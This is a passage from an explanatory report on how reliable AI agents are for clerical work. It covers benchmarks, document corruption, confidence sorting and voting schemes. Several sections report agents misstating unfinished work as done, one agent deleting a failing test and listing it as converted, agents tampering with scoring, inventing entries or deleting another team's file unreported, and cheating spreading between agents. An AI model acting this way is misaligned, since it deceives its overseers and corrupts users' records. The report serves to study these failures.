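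Solving 69.6% of days is a strong result for a test this strict, but it isn't enough to leave the agent unsupervised. If each day had the same independent chance of success, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a work week about 16% of the time. The score also doesn't show how serious the failures were, because a day when the agent sent one report late counts the same as a day when it paid the wrong supplier.

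The simulated colleagues in ORGWorld are another source of doubt. According to *CoworkerBench* (2026), a similar test, they follow scripts that ORGWorld's designers wrote. Real colleagues misunderstand requests, forget them and change their minds, and a script can cover only some of this.

*CoworkerBench* also shows how an agent can fail a check with a single sentence. In one task, the agent is a financial analyst who owes the chief financial officer a board presentation by 16:00. At 09:45 somebody presses it to answer a loaded question. The agent is supposed to hold back, and if it replies "Most likely yes", it fails one of the task's nine checks. This is technically easy, but the agent has to recognise that a helpful-sounding reply would make a commitment it shouldn't make.

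### Long projects

AA-Briefcase covers work that is much less routine. Artificial Analysis had industry experts build projects that last several weeks, each with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. Graders check the results against a list of criteria and compare pairs of submissions for the quality of analysis and presentation.

The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a benchmark of 91 tasks, with files that include chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts and large data exports. When the benchmark was launched in mid-2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met all the criteria on 3% of the tasks. Strict scoring can't be the only reason for this low figure. No model scored above 50% on 31 of the tasks, so the models were missing a large part of what the experts wanted. Newer models may do considerably better.

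The research group Epoch AI tested agents on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the results to the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%.

This 65% includes partial credit, so it isn't comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 62.5% on ShellBench. It means the work lacked about a third of what the group wanted. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

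An agent's failure to plan a research project is weak evidence of whether it can post invoices. These results are useful here mainly as a reason not to judge what an agent can do by job title. An analyst's week can include both kinds of work, and an agent that handles the weekly figures without trouble may still write a poor report on them.

### Why 98% and 62% can both be true

The scores below come from different models and months, so they don't rank the tests by difficulty.

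| Test | Work | What counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser office tasks | Edit a supplied file | Share of items correct | Claude Opus 5.5, 98% (December 2026) |
| WorkBench | Small changes to office records | Correct final state | Claude Opus 4.8, 89% (June 2026) |
| ORGWorld | A nine-hour day | Every duty done, nothing prohibited | Claude Fable 5.2, 70% (December 2026) |
| ShellBench | Personal requests among about 188 files | Every criterion met | GPT-6 Astra, 62.5% (December 2026) |
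| EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA | Operations in large business systems | Database checks | Claude Fable 5, 51% (July 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | Parts of projects lasting weeks | Every criterion met | Claude Fable 5, 3% (mid-2026) |

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the browser tasks and 62.5% on ShellBench, so a difference between models can't explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because a ShellBench task counts as passed only if the agent meets every criterion. If failures were spread at random across tasks with seven or eight criteria each, an agent that met 98% of criteria would pass about 86% of tasks, and a 62.5% pass rate would correspond to meeting about 94% of criteria. By this rough estimate, GPT-6 Astra made small mistakes about three times as often on ShellBench as on the browser tasks.

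Partial credit made little difference to Claude Opus 5.5's browser score, however. Opus lost points only on the two tasks with drawn lines, so it would have scored about 96% even under an all-or-nothing rule. On ShellBench, it passed 53% of attempts at the highest reasoning setting. Most of that gap must come from differences in the tasks and in what the graders checked.

The success rate on the restaurant task depends heavily on what the graders check. A test that checked only the choice of restaurant would have reported 98% success on the same 846 attempts that ShellBench scored at 26%. The task also suggests that disorder in the files is less of an obstacle than one might expect. The agents had to notice an outdated listing and tell two branches of a restaurant apart, and nearly all of them did. When they failed, it was usually because they left out part of what the user had asked for.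 But this is only one task, and the files in other workspaces may mislead more agents.

Agents seem to have more trouble when their duties are unclear. In the browser example, the brief names the cell to fill in. In another ShellBench task, the agent's plan had to allow for a school pickup, and 646 of 846 attempts failed that criterion. An answer could fail just by not mentioning the pickup. Offices have many duties like this. For example, a request to pay an invoice may not mention that payments above a certain sum need a second signature, because everyone who works there knows it.

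Length also matters, but less simply than multiplying success rates across steps would suggest. Success depends on the number of chances to go wrong and how risky each one is. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of ORGWorld's nine-hour days but passed only 61.9% of attempts on ShellBench's much smaller tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.4% on ORGWorld and 58.7% on ShellBench. A simulated day may consist largely of easy work and waiting for colleagues, while a 43-word request can contain several easily missed conditions that must all be met.

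Researchers' choice of tasks also lowers some scores. Before accepting a task, ShellBench's reviewers used trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 to help judge its difficulty. Tasks that every model completes easily are of little use in a benchmark, but an office may have thousands of them. The failure rate on a test designed to be difficult is therefore probably higher than on an average day's requests.

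### Which tests resemble routine work

WorkBench comes closest to a batch of similar tasks. It has ten tasks from each of 69 templates, so the same kind of request recurs with different names and dates, and each task has one correct result. The browser tasks closely match the individual edits a clerk makes, particularly when someone else has already decided what to change. EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA has the scale of a large company's software, and a program can check the results.

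ORGWorld most closely matches a clerk's working day, but it combines routine duties with a project that depends on other people. A day fails if either part goes wrong, so Fable 5.2 must have completed all the routine duties on at least 69.6% of days, and possibly on many more. An accounts office that wants to automate only the routine part would need the success rate for routine duties alone.

ShellBench is based on requests people made in their private lives. Checking a bill or arranging an appointment is similar to clerical work, but planning a group dinner is less similar. AA-Briefcase and Epoch's tasks require judgement about what is worth saying, which a clerk posting invoices rarely needs.

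These tests measure how often an agent succeeds at varied tasks, and none has an agent process a thousand similar items in a row. An office with a stack of invoices has one task with many small variations. The agent's error rate on those invoices could be much lower than on any of these tests if it handles that task well, or much higher if it mishandles one common type of invoice.

The office also has some control over which test its work resembles. Posting an invoice is much like a browser task if the office writes down the rule for credit notes, lists the account codes, and supplies each invoice with its purchase order. It is more like a ShellBench task if the agent has to find the order among 188 files and discover from an old email that the supplier has changed banks.

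## Do models notice and report their own mistakes?

When an agent flags a doubtful invoice, a clerk can resolve it in a few minutes. But the clerk has no reason to look at a *silent error*, a mistake in work that the agent reports as complete and correct. Flagging saves more checking as volume grows. Suppose an agent gets 1% of invoices wrong. If it flags every mistake and nothing else, the clerk checks 10 invoices in a batch of 1,000 and 100 in a batch of 10,000. If it flags nothing, the clerk has to check every invoice to find the same mistakes. An agent that flags 90% of its mistakes is still very useful, but only if the office can tolerate the other 10%, because finding them means checking every invoice the agent didn't flag.

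### Edits that should cancel out

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much models damage documents when nobody checks their work between edits. The three Microsoft researchers built a benchmark, DELEGATE-52, with 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, Python programming, crystallography and music notation. Each set comes with five to ten editing tasks and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the model doesn't need.

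Grading so many edits would normally require someone to write out the correct result of each one. The researchers avoided this by pairing every edit with another that reverses it. In one accounting task, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, with no record of the first, the model is asked to merge those files into one ledger in date order. Two perfect edits would restore the original content, so any difference counts as damage.

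For each field, the researchers wrote a program that compares content and ignores harmless differences in form. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 in a recipe lowers the score a lot, but writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not affect it.

A full run is ten such pairs, or 20 edits. In the table, a score of 100 means the document is undamaged, and a large failure is a drop of at least 10 points over one pair of edits.

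| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 66.0 | 53% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 69% |
| Grok 4 | 91.7 | 59.3 | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 80% |
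| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 72% |
| o3 | 85.2 | 48.2 | 79% |
| o1 | 86.4 | 48.1 | 78% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 83.3 | 46.8 | 78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.3 | 45.1 | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 35.8 | 81% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 35.5 | 86% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.1 | 19.2 | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |
| GPT-5 nano | 30.3 | 10.0 | 97% |

On average, the three best models lost 25% of the content, and all 19 models lost about half. A short trial would have predicted these results poorly, because GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

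The errors behind the 25% were spread unevenly across documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no large failures in 62% of its runs, and large failures in the rest caused 86% of its total loss. A rough calculation from these figures puts the loss from large failures at about 40 points for each run that had one, and the loss from smaller errors at about 3 points per run.

A reviewer might notice a loss of 40 points more easily than a single wrong digit, but the kind of damage also matters. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. A program that counts lines can detect that 12 are missing from a ledger, but not that 12 expenses are now in the wrong category.

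Python code was the main exception. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98 after 20 edits, and 17 of the 19 models met that standard for Python. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models did worse on ordinary prose and specialised formats, including earnings statements. They also struggled more with tasks that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting, merging and classifying, than with local edits.

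Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Removing the unneeded documents from the context raised its average from 71.5 to 77.8.

All four OpenAI models that the researchers tested did worse with a basic harness for reading and writing files and running code, even though a program can change one line without touching the rest. Scores fell by 6 points on average, and by 3 points for GPT-5.4. The models needed about 8 to 12 tool calls per task, which filled their context with two to five times as much input. The researchers had also excluded tasks that a short program could finish, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so the models often rewrote files by hand. Code tools did raise scores in Artificial Analysis' office tests, where the agents would otherwise have had to work from screenshots.

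DELEGATE-52 also provides some evidence on whether a model can recognise damage. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 nearly 10,000 restored documents beside their originals and asked it to rate how well the meaning matched. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the scores from the comparison programs. Among documents of similar length, where missing text couldn't reveal the damage, the correlation was only 0.47. GPT-5.4 tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they looked much like the originals, so an office relying on it to check its ledgers would have missed much of the damage.

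### How much of this would happen in an office?

The paper's title attracted a lot of attention, and the researchers responded with a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe the benchmark as a stress test of editing with little human checking. It doesn't measure whether users got what they wanted, and their simple harness doesn't represent commercial systems built for a particular job. They write that such systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. They also put the loss for strong models at 19% to 34%, which matches the top five rows of the table.

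These are reasonable limits on the claim, though the note includes no measurements of how much verification helps. The result still applies to someone who gives a document to a chatbot 20 times and never compares the versions.

Reversing edits also has weaknesses, most of which the paper acknowledges. It can't show which of the two edits caused the damage. A model can do the first edit badly in a way that is easy to undo and still score well. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, found that models had carried out only part of the instruction in about one in six edits, so some scores may be too high. The method also excludes tasks that can't be exactly reversed, and every instruction is complete, so the model never has to ask what the user meant.

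However, the editing is more demanding than most bookkeeping. An office that wanted its ledger in euros would make a converted copy and keep the original. It would have no reason to convert the copy back and use the result as the new ledger, let alone ten times. Posting an invoice adds a line without changing the earlier ones, which is closer to the local changes that models handled better.

The failures also seem to cluster. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a large failure in 6.5% of first pairs. If every later pair had carried the same independent risk, 49% of runs would have contained a large failure by the end, but only 38% did. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives 78%, but the actual figure was 55%. Some documents and tasks must be much riskier than others, and an office could find out which by testing its own.

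Models were improving quickly on this test. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7, and the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 scored 71.5. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in the table and probably do less damage, so the 25% is best read as a figure for early 2026.

### Work reported as finished

In DELEGATE-52, the models only had to return files. Most office agents also finish with a message describing what they did, and a busy manager may read only that. These messages can be unreliable. In browser tasks, Artificial Analysis found that agents reported 349 of 400 imperfect attempts as done without mentioning a limitation.

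Software development provides the most detailed evidence, because hidden tests can check each claim. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested eleven models on 101 assignments in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. The agent gets a short briefing and must find the remaining requirements by asking colleagues and searching the company's records. These requirements are spread over six colleagues on average, and the agent ends by writing a handover note (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*).

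Of the requirements that agents reported as completed, 31% failed their tests. A reader can't tell from the list of completed requirements which ones are unfinished or wrong. The share of failures that go unreported is a different figure, because it also depends on how many failures the agents admit.

The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests but completed only seven and eight of the 101 assignments. When Xuan supplied all the requirements at the start, GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, each passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no more assignments. Missing information therefore explains only part of the agents' trouble. They also put off questions and never returned to them, or learned a requirement and implemented only half of it.

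In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), coding agents keep extending their own earlier code. They reported completion without naming any shortcoming in 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of the steps they failed, so such a report is weak evidence that the step passed. The two Claude models reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37%.

The agents stopped because their own tests passed, but those tests were based on the same misunderstanding as the work. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, and most models typically stopped with more than an hour left. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote software for laying out web pages that passed every public test but incorrectly sized a feature called floats. Only two public tests covered floats, while the 22 hidden tests of that feature could expose the error. Likewise, an accounts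 agent that has misread the rule for amounts can recheck its entries repeatedly without finding the mistake.

A report can also be false when the work itself is good. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". The clerical equivalent is entering an invoice correctly in another company's ledger. In the paper's collection, 69% of the false claims overstated success, and the most common kind was saying that unfinished work was complete.

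Sometimes the agent notices a problem but leaves it out of its report. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to convert a set of tests to a new format and deleted one that kept failing. The agent mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning, but in its summary for the user it listed the tests as converted, with a green tick. An office could catch a case like this by reading the reasoning, but the float error would not have appeared there.

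Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. This is compatible with the 31% in SWE-CoWork because the 2% covers only severe cases and is a share of all sessions, including those that went well, while the 31% is a share of individual requirements in a test that agents almost always failed.

### Cheating is different from a slip

An agent that reads 83 as 88 has made a slip, and the office finds out when the account fails to reconcile. An agent that can't reconcile an account and posts an invented £5 expense to make the totals agree has cheated, and the reconciliation passes. The distinction matters in practice because ordinary checks catch many slips but miss records that an agent has falsified to pass them.

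In its own tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. Applying this definition doesn't require judging the model's motives.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that cheating includes tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

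| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences near the top mean little, but the gap between top and bottom is far too large to be chance. Cheating is more likely where honest work can get stuck, such as when a reconciliation won't balance or a form rejects a blank field. An agent gains nothing by cheating on a legible invoice, so a rate of 4.1% doesn't imply 41 cheats in 1,000 invoices.

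Cheating can also spread between agents that share records. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% did so after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Suppose an office runs 20 agents on one pile of invoices with a shared log. If one agent invents a purchase order number to get past a required field, the office should both correct that entry and remove it from the log that the other agents read.

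Asking the agent afterwards is not a reliable way to find cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that five leading models all took forbidden shortcuts in AISI's cybersecurity tests and, when asked later, described this as wrong less than half the time. AISI counted the cheats by having another model read the full record of each run, and it treats the counts as minimums because that model can miss some.

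### Can stated confidence sort the work?

An agent could be more useful if it gave a confidence score for each invoice instead of declaring the whole batch done. The office would then accept the entries with the highest scores and have a clerk check the rest.

The final reports in *Multi-step SWE* allow a rough test of this idea with only two levels of confidence, "complete" and "anything else". Agents reported something other than "complete" in 48% of failed steps and 27% of passed ones, so the reports are a real but weak signal of failure. Suppose an invoice agent with 99% accuracy raised doubts at the same rates. In a batch of 1,000, it would mark 272 invoices for review, including about five of the ten mistakes. Checking 272 invoices at random would find about three.

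A numerical confidence could work better, because the office can choose how many items to check. But the model must generally give wrong invoices lower confidence than right ones, which is called discrimination, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models each make about ten mistakes in 1,000 invoices. The first gives every invoice a confidence of 99%, so the clerk can't tell which to check first. The second gives 900 invoices a confidence of 99.8% and the other 100 a confidence of 92%. Checking those 100 should reveal about eight mistakes and leave about two.

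A badly calibrated model can still be useful for sorting invoices by confidence. If its confidence is 99.99% where it should be 99.8%, and 99% where it should be 92%, the invoices are still in the right order.

In general, let N be the number of items, e the error rate, c the share of all mistakes that fall among the checked items, and d the share of those that the clerk finds and corrects. The number of mistakes left is

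N × e × (1 − c × d).

The table applies this to 1,000 invoices with ten expected mistakes. The clerk checks the least certain 10% and corrects every mistake among them, so d is 1. The last column assumes the remaining mistakes are independent.

| Share of mistakes among the least certain 100 | Mistakes left | Error rate among the 900 unchecked | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (confidence is useless) | 9 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
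| 50% | 5 | 0.56% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 2 | 0.22% | 14% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.06% | 61% |

Even with a good filter, therefore, the total is probably wrong, although most of the individual invoices are correct. If the clerk overlooks one mistake in ten, the number of remaining mistakes in the 80% row rises from two to 2.8.

The Princeton results are a reason for caution about which row to expect, because newer models were no better at discrimination on general-assistant tasks. Those tasks are more varied than invoices, though. An office could measure the share directly by running the agent on old invoices for which the office already knows the correct entries.

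The wording of the question matters too. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a paper on estimating agents' confidence, counts an office agent as successful only if it fully achieves the user's main objective, keeps the system's records consistent and complies with its policies. An agent might be rightly certain that it copied an invoice amount correctly but never consider that the payment needed a second signature. If the office asks only about the amount, it will accept that invoice.

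A model that misunderstands a rule will usually be as confident about the wrong entries as about the right ones. Sorting by confidence won't expose credit notes that the model has confidently booked as charges, so the clerk also needs to check a few accepted entries of every kind. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of accepted entries are wrong, the office would need to find no mistakes in a random sample of about 1,500 drawn from several batches.

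## How far do splitting, voting, checking and code raise reliability?

Sorting entries by confidence shows a clerk where to look but leaves the model's error rate unchanged. An office can also reduce the number of mistakes that get through by splitting a job into small pieces (*decomposition*), having the model do each piece several times and taking a vote, running automatic checks, or having a program do the repetitive part.

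### A million moves without a mistake

MAKER, a system from the technology company Cognizant's AI lab, takes splitting and voting to an extreme. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The single models in the dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking" had collapsed at about eight disks, or 255 moves.

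MAKER uses a new model call for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a short procedure. The procedure is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. Because the prompt leaves out the earlier answers, it stays short and contains no old mistakes for the model to copy.

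An ordinary program then discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, including any whose position doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Each remaining answer counts as one vote for its move and position. The model answers at least three times, and voting continues until one answer has three more votes than any other. The program then passes the winning position to the next call.

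To see why this works, let p be the chance that a single answer is right, and suppose that all wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case. Voting stops when one candidate is k votes ahead. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes, and that particular sequence has probability p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. The same ratio therefore holds between the total chances of a right and a wrong result, and since these add up to 1,

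P(right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The table applies the formula to a model that gets 99% of moves right.

| Lead required | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Average votes per move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 1 | almost 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.04 | almost 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.06 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.08 | 99% |

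Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes about a third more votes and makes a run that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. A shorter chain needs a smaller lead. For 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy, a lead of two gives a 90% chance of a perfect run and a lead of three gives 99.9%, compared with 0.004% without voting.

The researchers chose their model by measuring error rates on random samples of moves. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, got 0.22% of them wrong. Without voting, it would have made about 2,300 mistakes over the whole puzzle at that rate. The formula gives it a 99% chance of making none if the winning answer must lead by three votes, but less than 1% if it must lead by two. Meyerson and colleagues projected that the run would cost about $3,500, or a third of a cent per move. The reasoning model o3-mini made slightly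 fewer mistakes but would have cost $9,400. The open model gpt-oss-20b would have cost only $1,700 despite getting 3.6% of moves wrong, but the service that hosted it was less dependable.

The full run contained no mistakes. A single success can't establish a 99% success rate, but the voting record supports the formula. Most votes ended as early as possible, and the number of undecided moves then fell exponentially from round to round.

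### How the cost grows

If an office wants a chance t of completing s steps without a mistake, the lead it needs is

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up.

For long tasks, the required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. If each vote is correct with probability p = 99%, increasing the lead by one vote allows a task about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. Each step takes roughly k/(2p − 1) votes, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to s × ln(s), only a little faster than the number of steps.

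The cost rises much faster if each call handles several moves, because two answers count as the same vote only if the whole sequence matches. For m moves per call, the paper's formula divides the cost by p^(m−1), where p is the accuracy per move. At 99% accuracy, ten moves per call cost 9% more than single moves, 100 moves cost 2.7 times as much, and 1,000 moves about 23,000 times as much. The formula leaves out the saving from sending the instructions once for several moves, so small groups could be cheaper than single moves.

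### Which work meets the conditions?

Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) suggests that similar systems could operate across hospitals, factories and governments. Whether they could depends on how much of that work resembles a move in this puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues informally require that the model be likely to produce the right answer at each step, and that no wrong answer be more likely.

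Somebody also has to know how to split the task. The researchers supplied the procedure for the puzzle, and an office manual can supply one for posting an invoice, but not for finding out why an account doesn't reconcile. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers had gpt-4.1-mini vote both on how to split multiplication problems and on the answers to the pieces. With enough votes, it got every product of two five-digit numbers right and 95% of products of two six-digit numbers. A model can evidently find a way to split a well-known kind of problem, but tracing an accounting discrepancy is much less well defined than multiplication.

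Voting also requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. MAKER counts answers as the same only if they match exactly, which works for amounts and dates. But "Acme Ltd" and "Acme Limited" would count as different suppliers unless a program standardised the names first, and two replies to the same complaint would almost never match. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to check whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model would also make mistakes.

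Finally, errors have to differ between attempts. The researchers ran the same 10,000 moves twice, with about 22 mistakes per run, and found no move that went wrong both times. Independent errors would coincide on only 0.05 moves on average, so the test could rule out heavy repetition but could easily miss a few moves in a million that repeatedly go wrong.

At move 10,241 of the full run, the model kept reading the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and tried to put disk 13 on top of disk 2. The right answer needed 18 votes to win, and was helped by the wrong votes being split between two descriptions of the resulting position. A program that checked moves against the rules could have rejected the wrong move immediately, but MAKER's program checked only that no disk was missing.

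Discarding suspicious answers also reduced repeated errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but keeping them and repairing bad formatting led to many more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. An office that receives a garbled entry may therefore do better to request a new one than to repair it.

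### When every attempt makes the same mistake

Voting can't correct an error that recurs on every attempt. The table shows four ways about ten mistakes could be spread over 1,000 invoices, and how many would remain after voting on each invoice until one answer is three votes ahead. It assumes that all wrong attempts at an invoice give the same answer.

| Where the mistakes fall | Wrong after one attempt | Wrong after voting |
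|---|---|---|
| Every invoice has a 1% risk | 10 | 0.001 |
| 20 invoices have a 30% risk, the rest 0.4% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 10 invoices have a 60% risk, the rest 0.4% | 10 | 7.7 |
| The same 10 invoices always go wrong | 10 | 10 |

Once the chance of a wrong answer on an item passes 50%, more votes make the result worse. At 60%, a single answer is right 40% of the time, but voting until one answer leads by three votes gives the right answer only 23% of the time.

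Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Part of the shortfall probably comes from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones.

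The statistics of voting show how quickly shared errors use up the benefit. If N votes each have probability p of being right and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the share of right votes is

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. By this measure, N correlated votes are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, 15 votes are worth about 1.9, and even a million votes can't be worth more than two.

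The average correlation between models can still make a set of them look more reliable than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that no method of choosing among models' answers can succeed on a question that all of them get wrong. In a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, every model failed the same 17, or 5.2%. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models had predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is uncertain, because 17 problems are few and every model would also appear to fail a problem if its answer key were wrong.

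Better models don't necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong. Choosing dissimilar models helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the most varied groups gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100 on a broad knowledge test, compared with 9.9 for equally capable groups chosen without regard to variety.

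For invoices, the benefit of voting depends on the cause of the mistake. A model may misread a smudged 3 as an 8 on one attempt and read it correctly on the next, but if it misunderstands the rule for credit notes, it will probably make the same mistake every time. An office can find out which kind of mistake is more common by processing a few hundred old invoices five times each. In the browser-based office tests, only some mistakes recurred on every attempt.

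### Steps that are hard to recover from

Repeated errors do more damage in a chain. *LEAD* studies this with the Checkers Jumping puzzle, in which n red and n blue pieces on a row of 2n + 1 cells have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 with 13 pieces of each colour. The researchers gave the models the winning strategy and allowed no tools.

Splitting the puzzle was necessary. Making one call per move generally worked better than writing the whole solution in a single answer or letting the model make as many moves as it liked before restarting from the new position. GPT-5.2 was an exception on larger puzzles, where the restarting method worked better.

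But splitting wasn't sufficient, even with MAKER's method of voting. These are the results for OpenAI's o4-mini:

| Method | 11 pieces of each colour | 12 pieces | 13 pieces | Tokens per solution with 13 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0.5 million |
| One call per move, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% | 1.5 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% | 7.0 million |

Voting failed because the errors were concentrated on a few moves. For most moves, o4-mini was nearly always right, but with 12 or more pieces of each colour, it got some moves wrong more than half the time. Typically it chose a legal move and then miscopied the row, leaving out one piece from a long run of identical red ones. The next call received only the miscopied row, so it could not detect the missing piece. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most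 8% on any move, so voting could correct its mistakes.

LEAD's remedy is to give the model slightly more context when a step looks doubtful. It works as follows:

1. The model predicts the next move several times, using only the current position. If all the predictions agree, the program accepts the move.
2. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves from the current position. It also writes out eight moves from the position before that.
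3. The program discards a sequence from the earlier position if it contradicts the move already accepted, and asks for another.
4. Each remaining sequence gives one vote on the disputed move, and voting continues until one answer has a lead of three.

Writing out later moves can expose a contradiction caused by an earlier mistake. Starting from a different position can also help, because a step can be hard only when the model starts with it. With 15 pieces of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. When the researchers stopped combining sequences from different starting points, o4-mini's success with 13 pieces fell from 76% to zero.

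The method used almost five times as many tokens as voting on the 13-piece puzzle. It also depends on disagreement between votes to detect a hard step, and on the largest puzzles, votes from GPT-5.2 and a Qwen3 model were often unanimous for a wrong move. The researchers had to increase the first round to 70 votes to make unanimous mistakes less common.

*LEAD* also suggests numbering the pieces or the cells, a simpler remedy that the researchers didn't test. The model would then no longer have to copy a run of identical symbols. The disks in the Tower of Hanoi already have numbers. For a ledger, this would mean giving every line an identifier and carrying forward the line count as well as the balance, so that a missing line shows up at the next step.

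Different models had trouble with different moves in Checkers Jumping, but they shared mistakes on Colombian law. A plausible explanation is that copying slips come from each model's quirks, while legal misconceptions come from texts and tempting wrong options that affect many models. If so, a second model would be more useful for catching miscopied digits than for checking how the first one interprets a tax rule.

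### Programs in place of repeated steps

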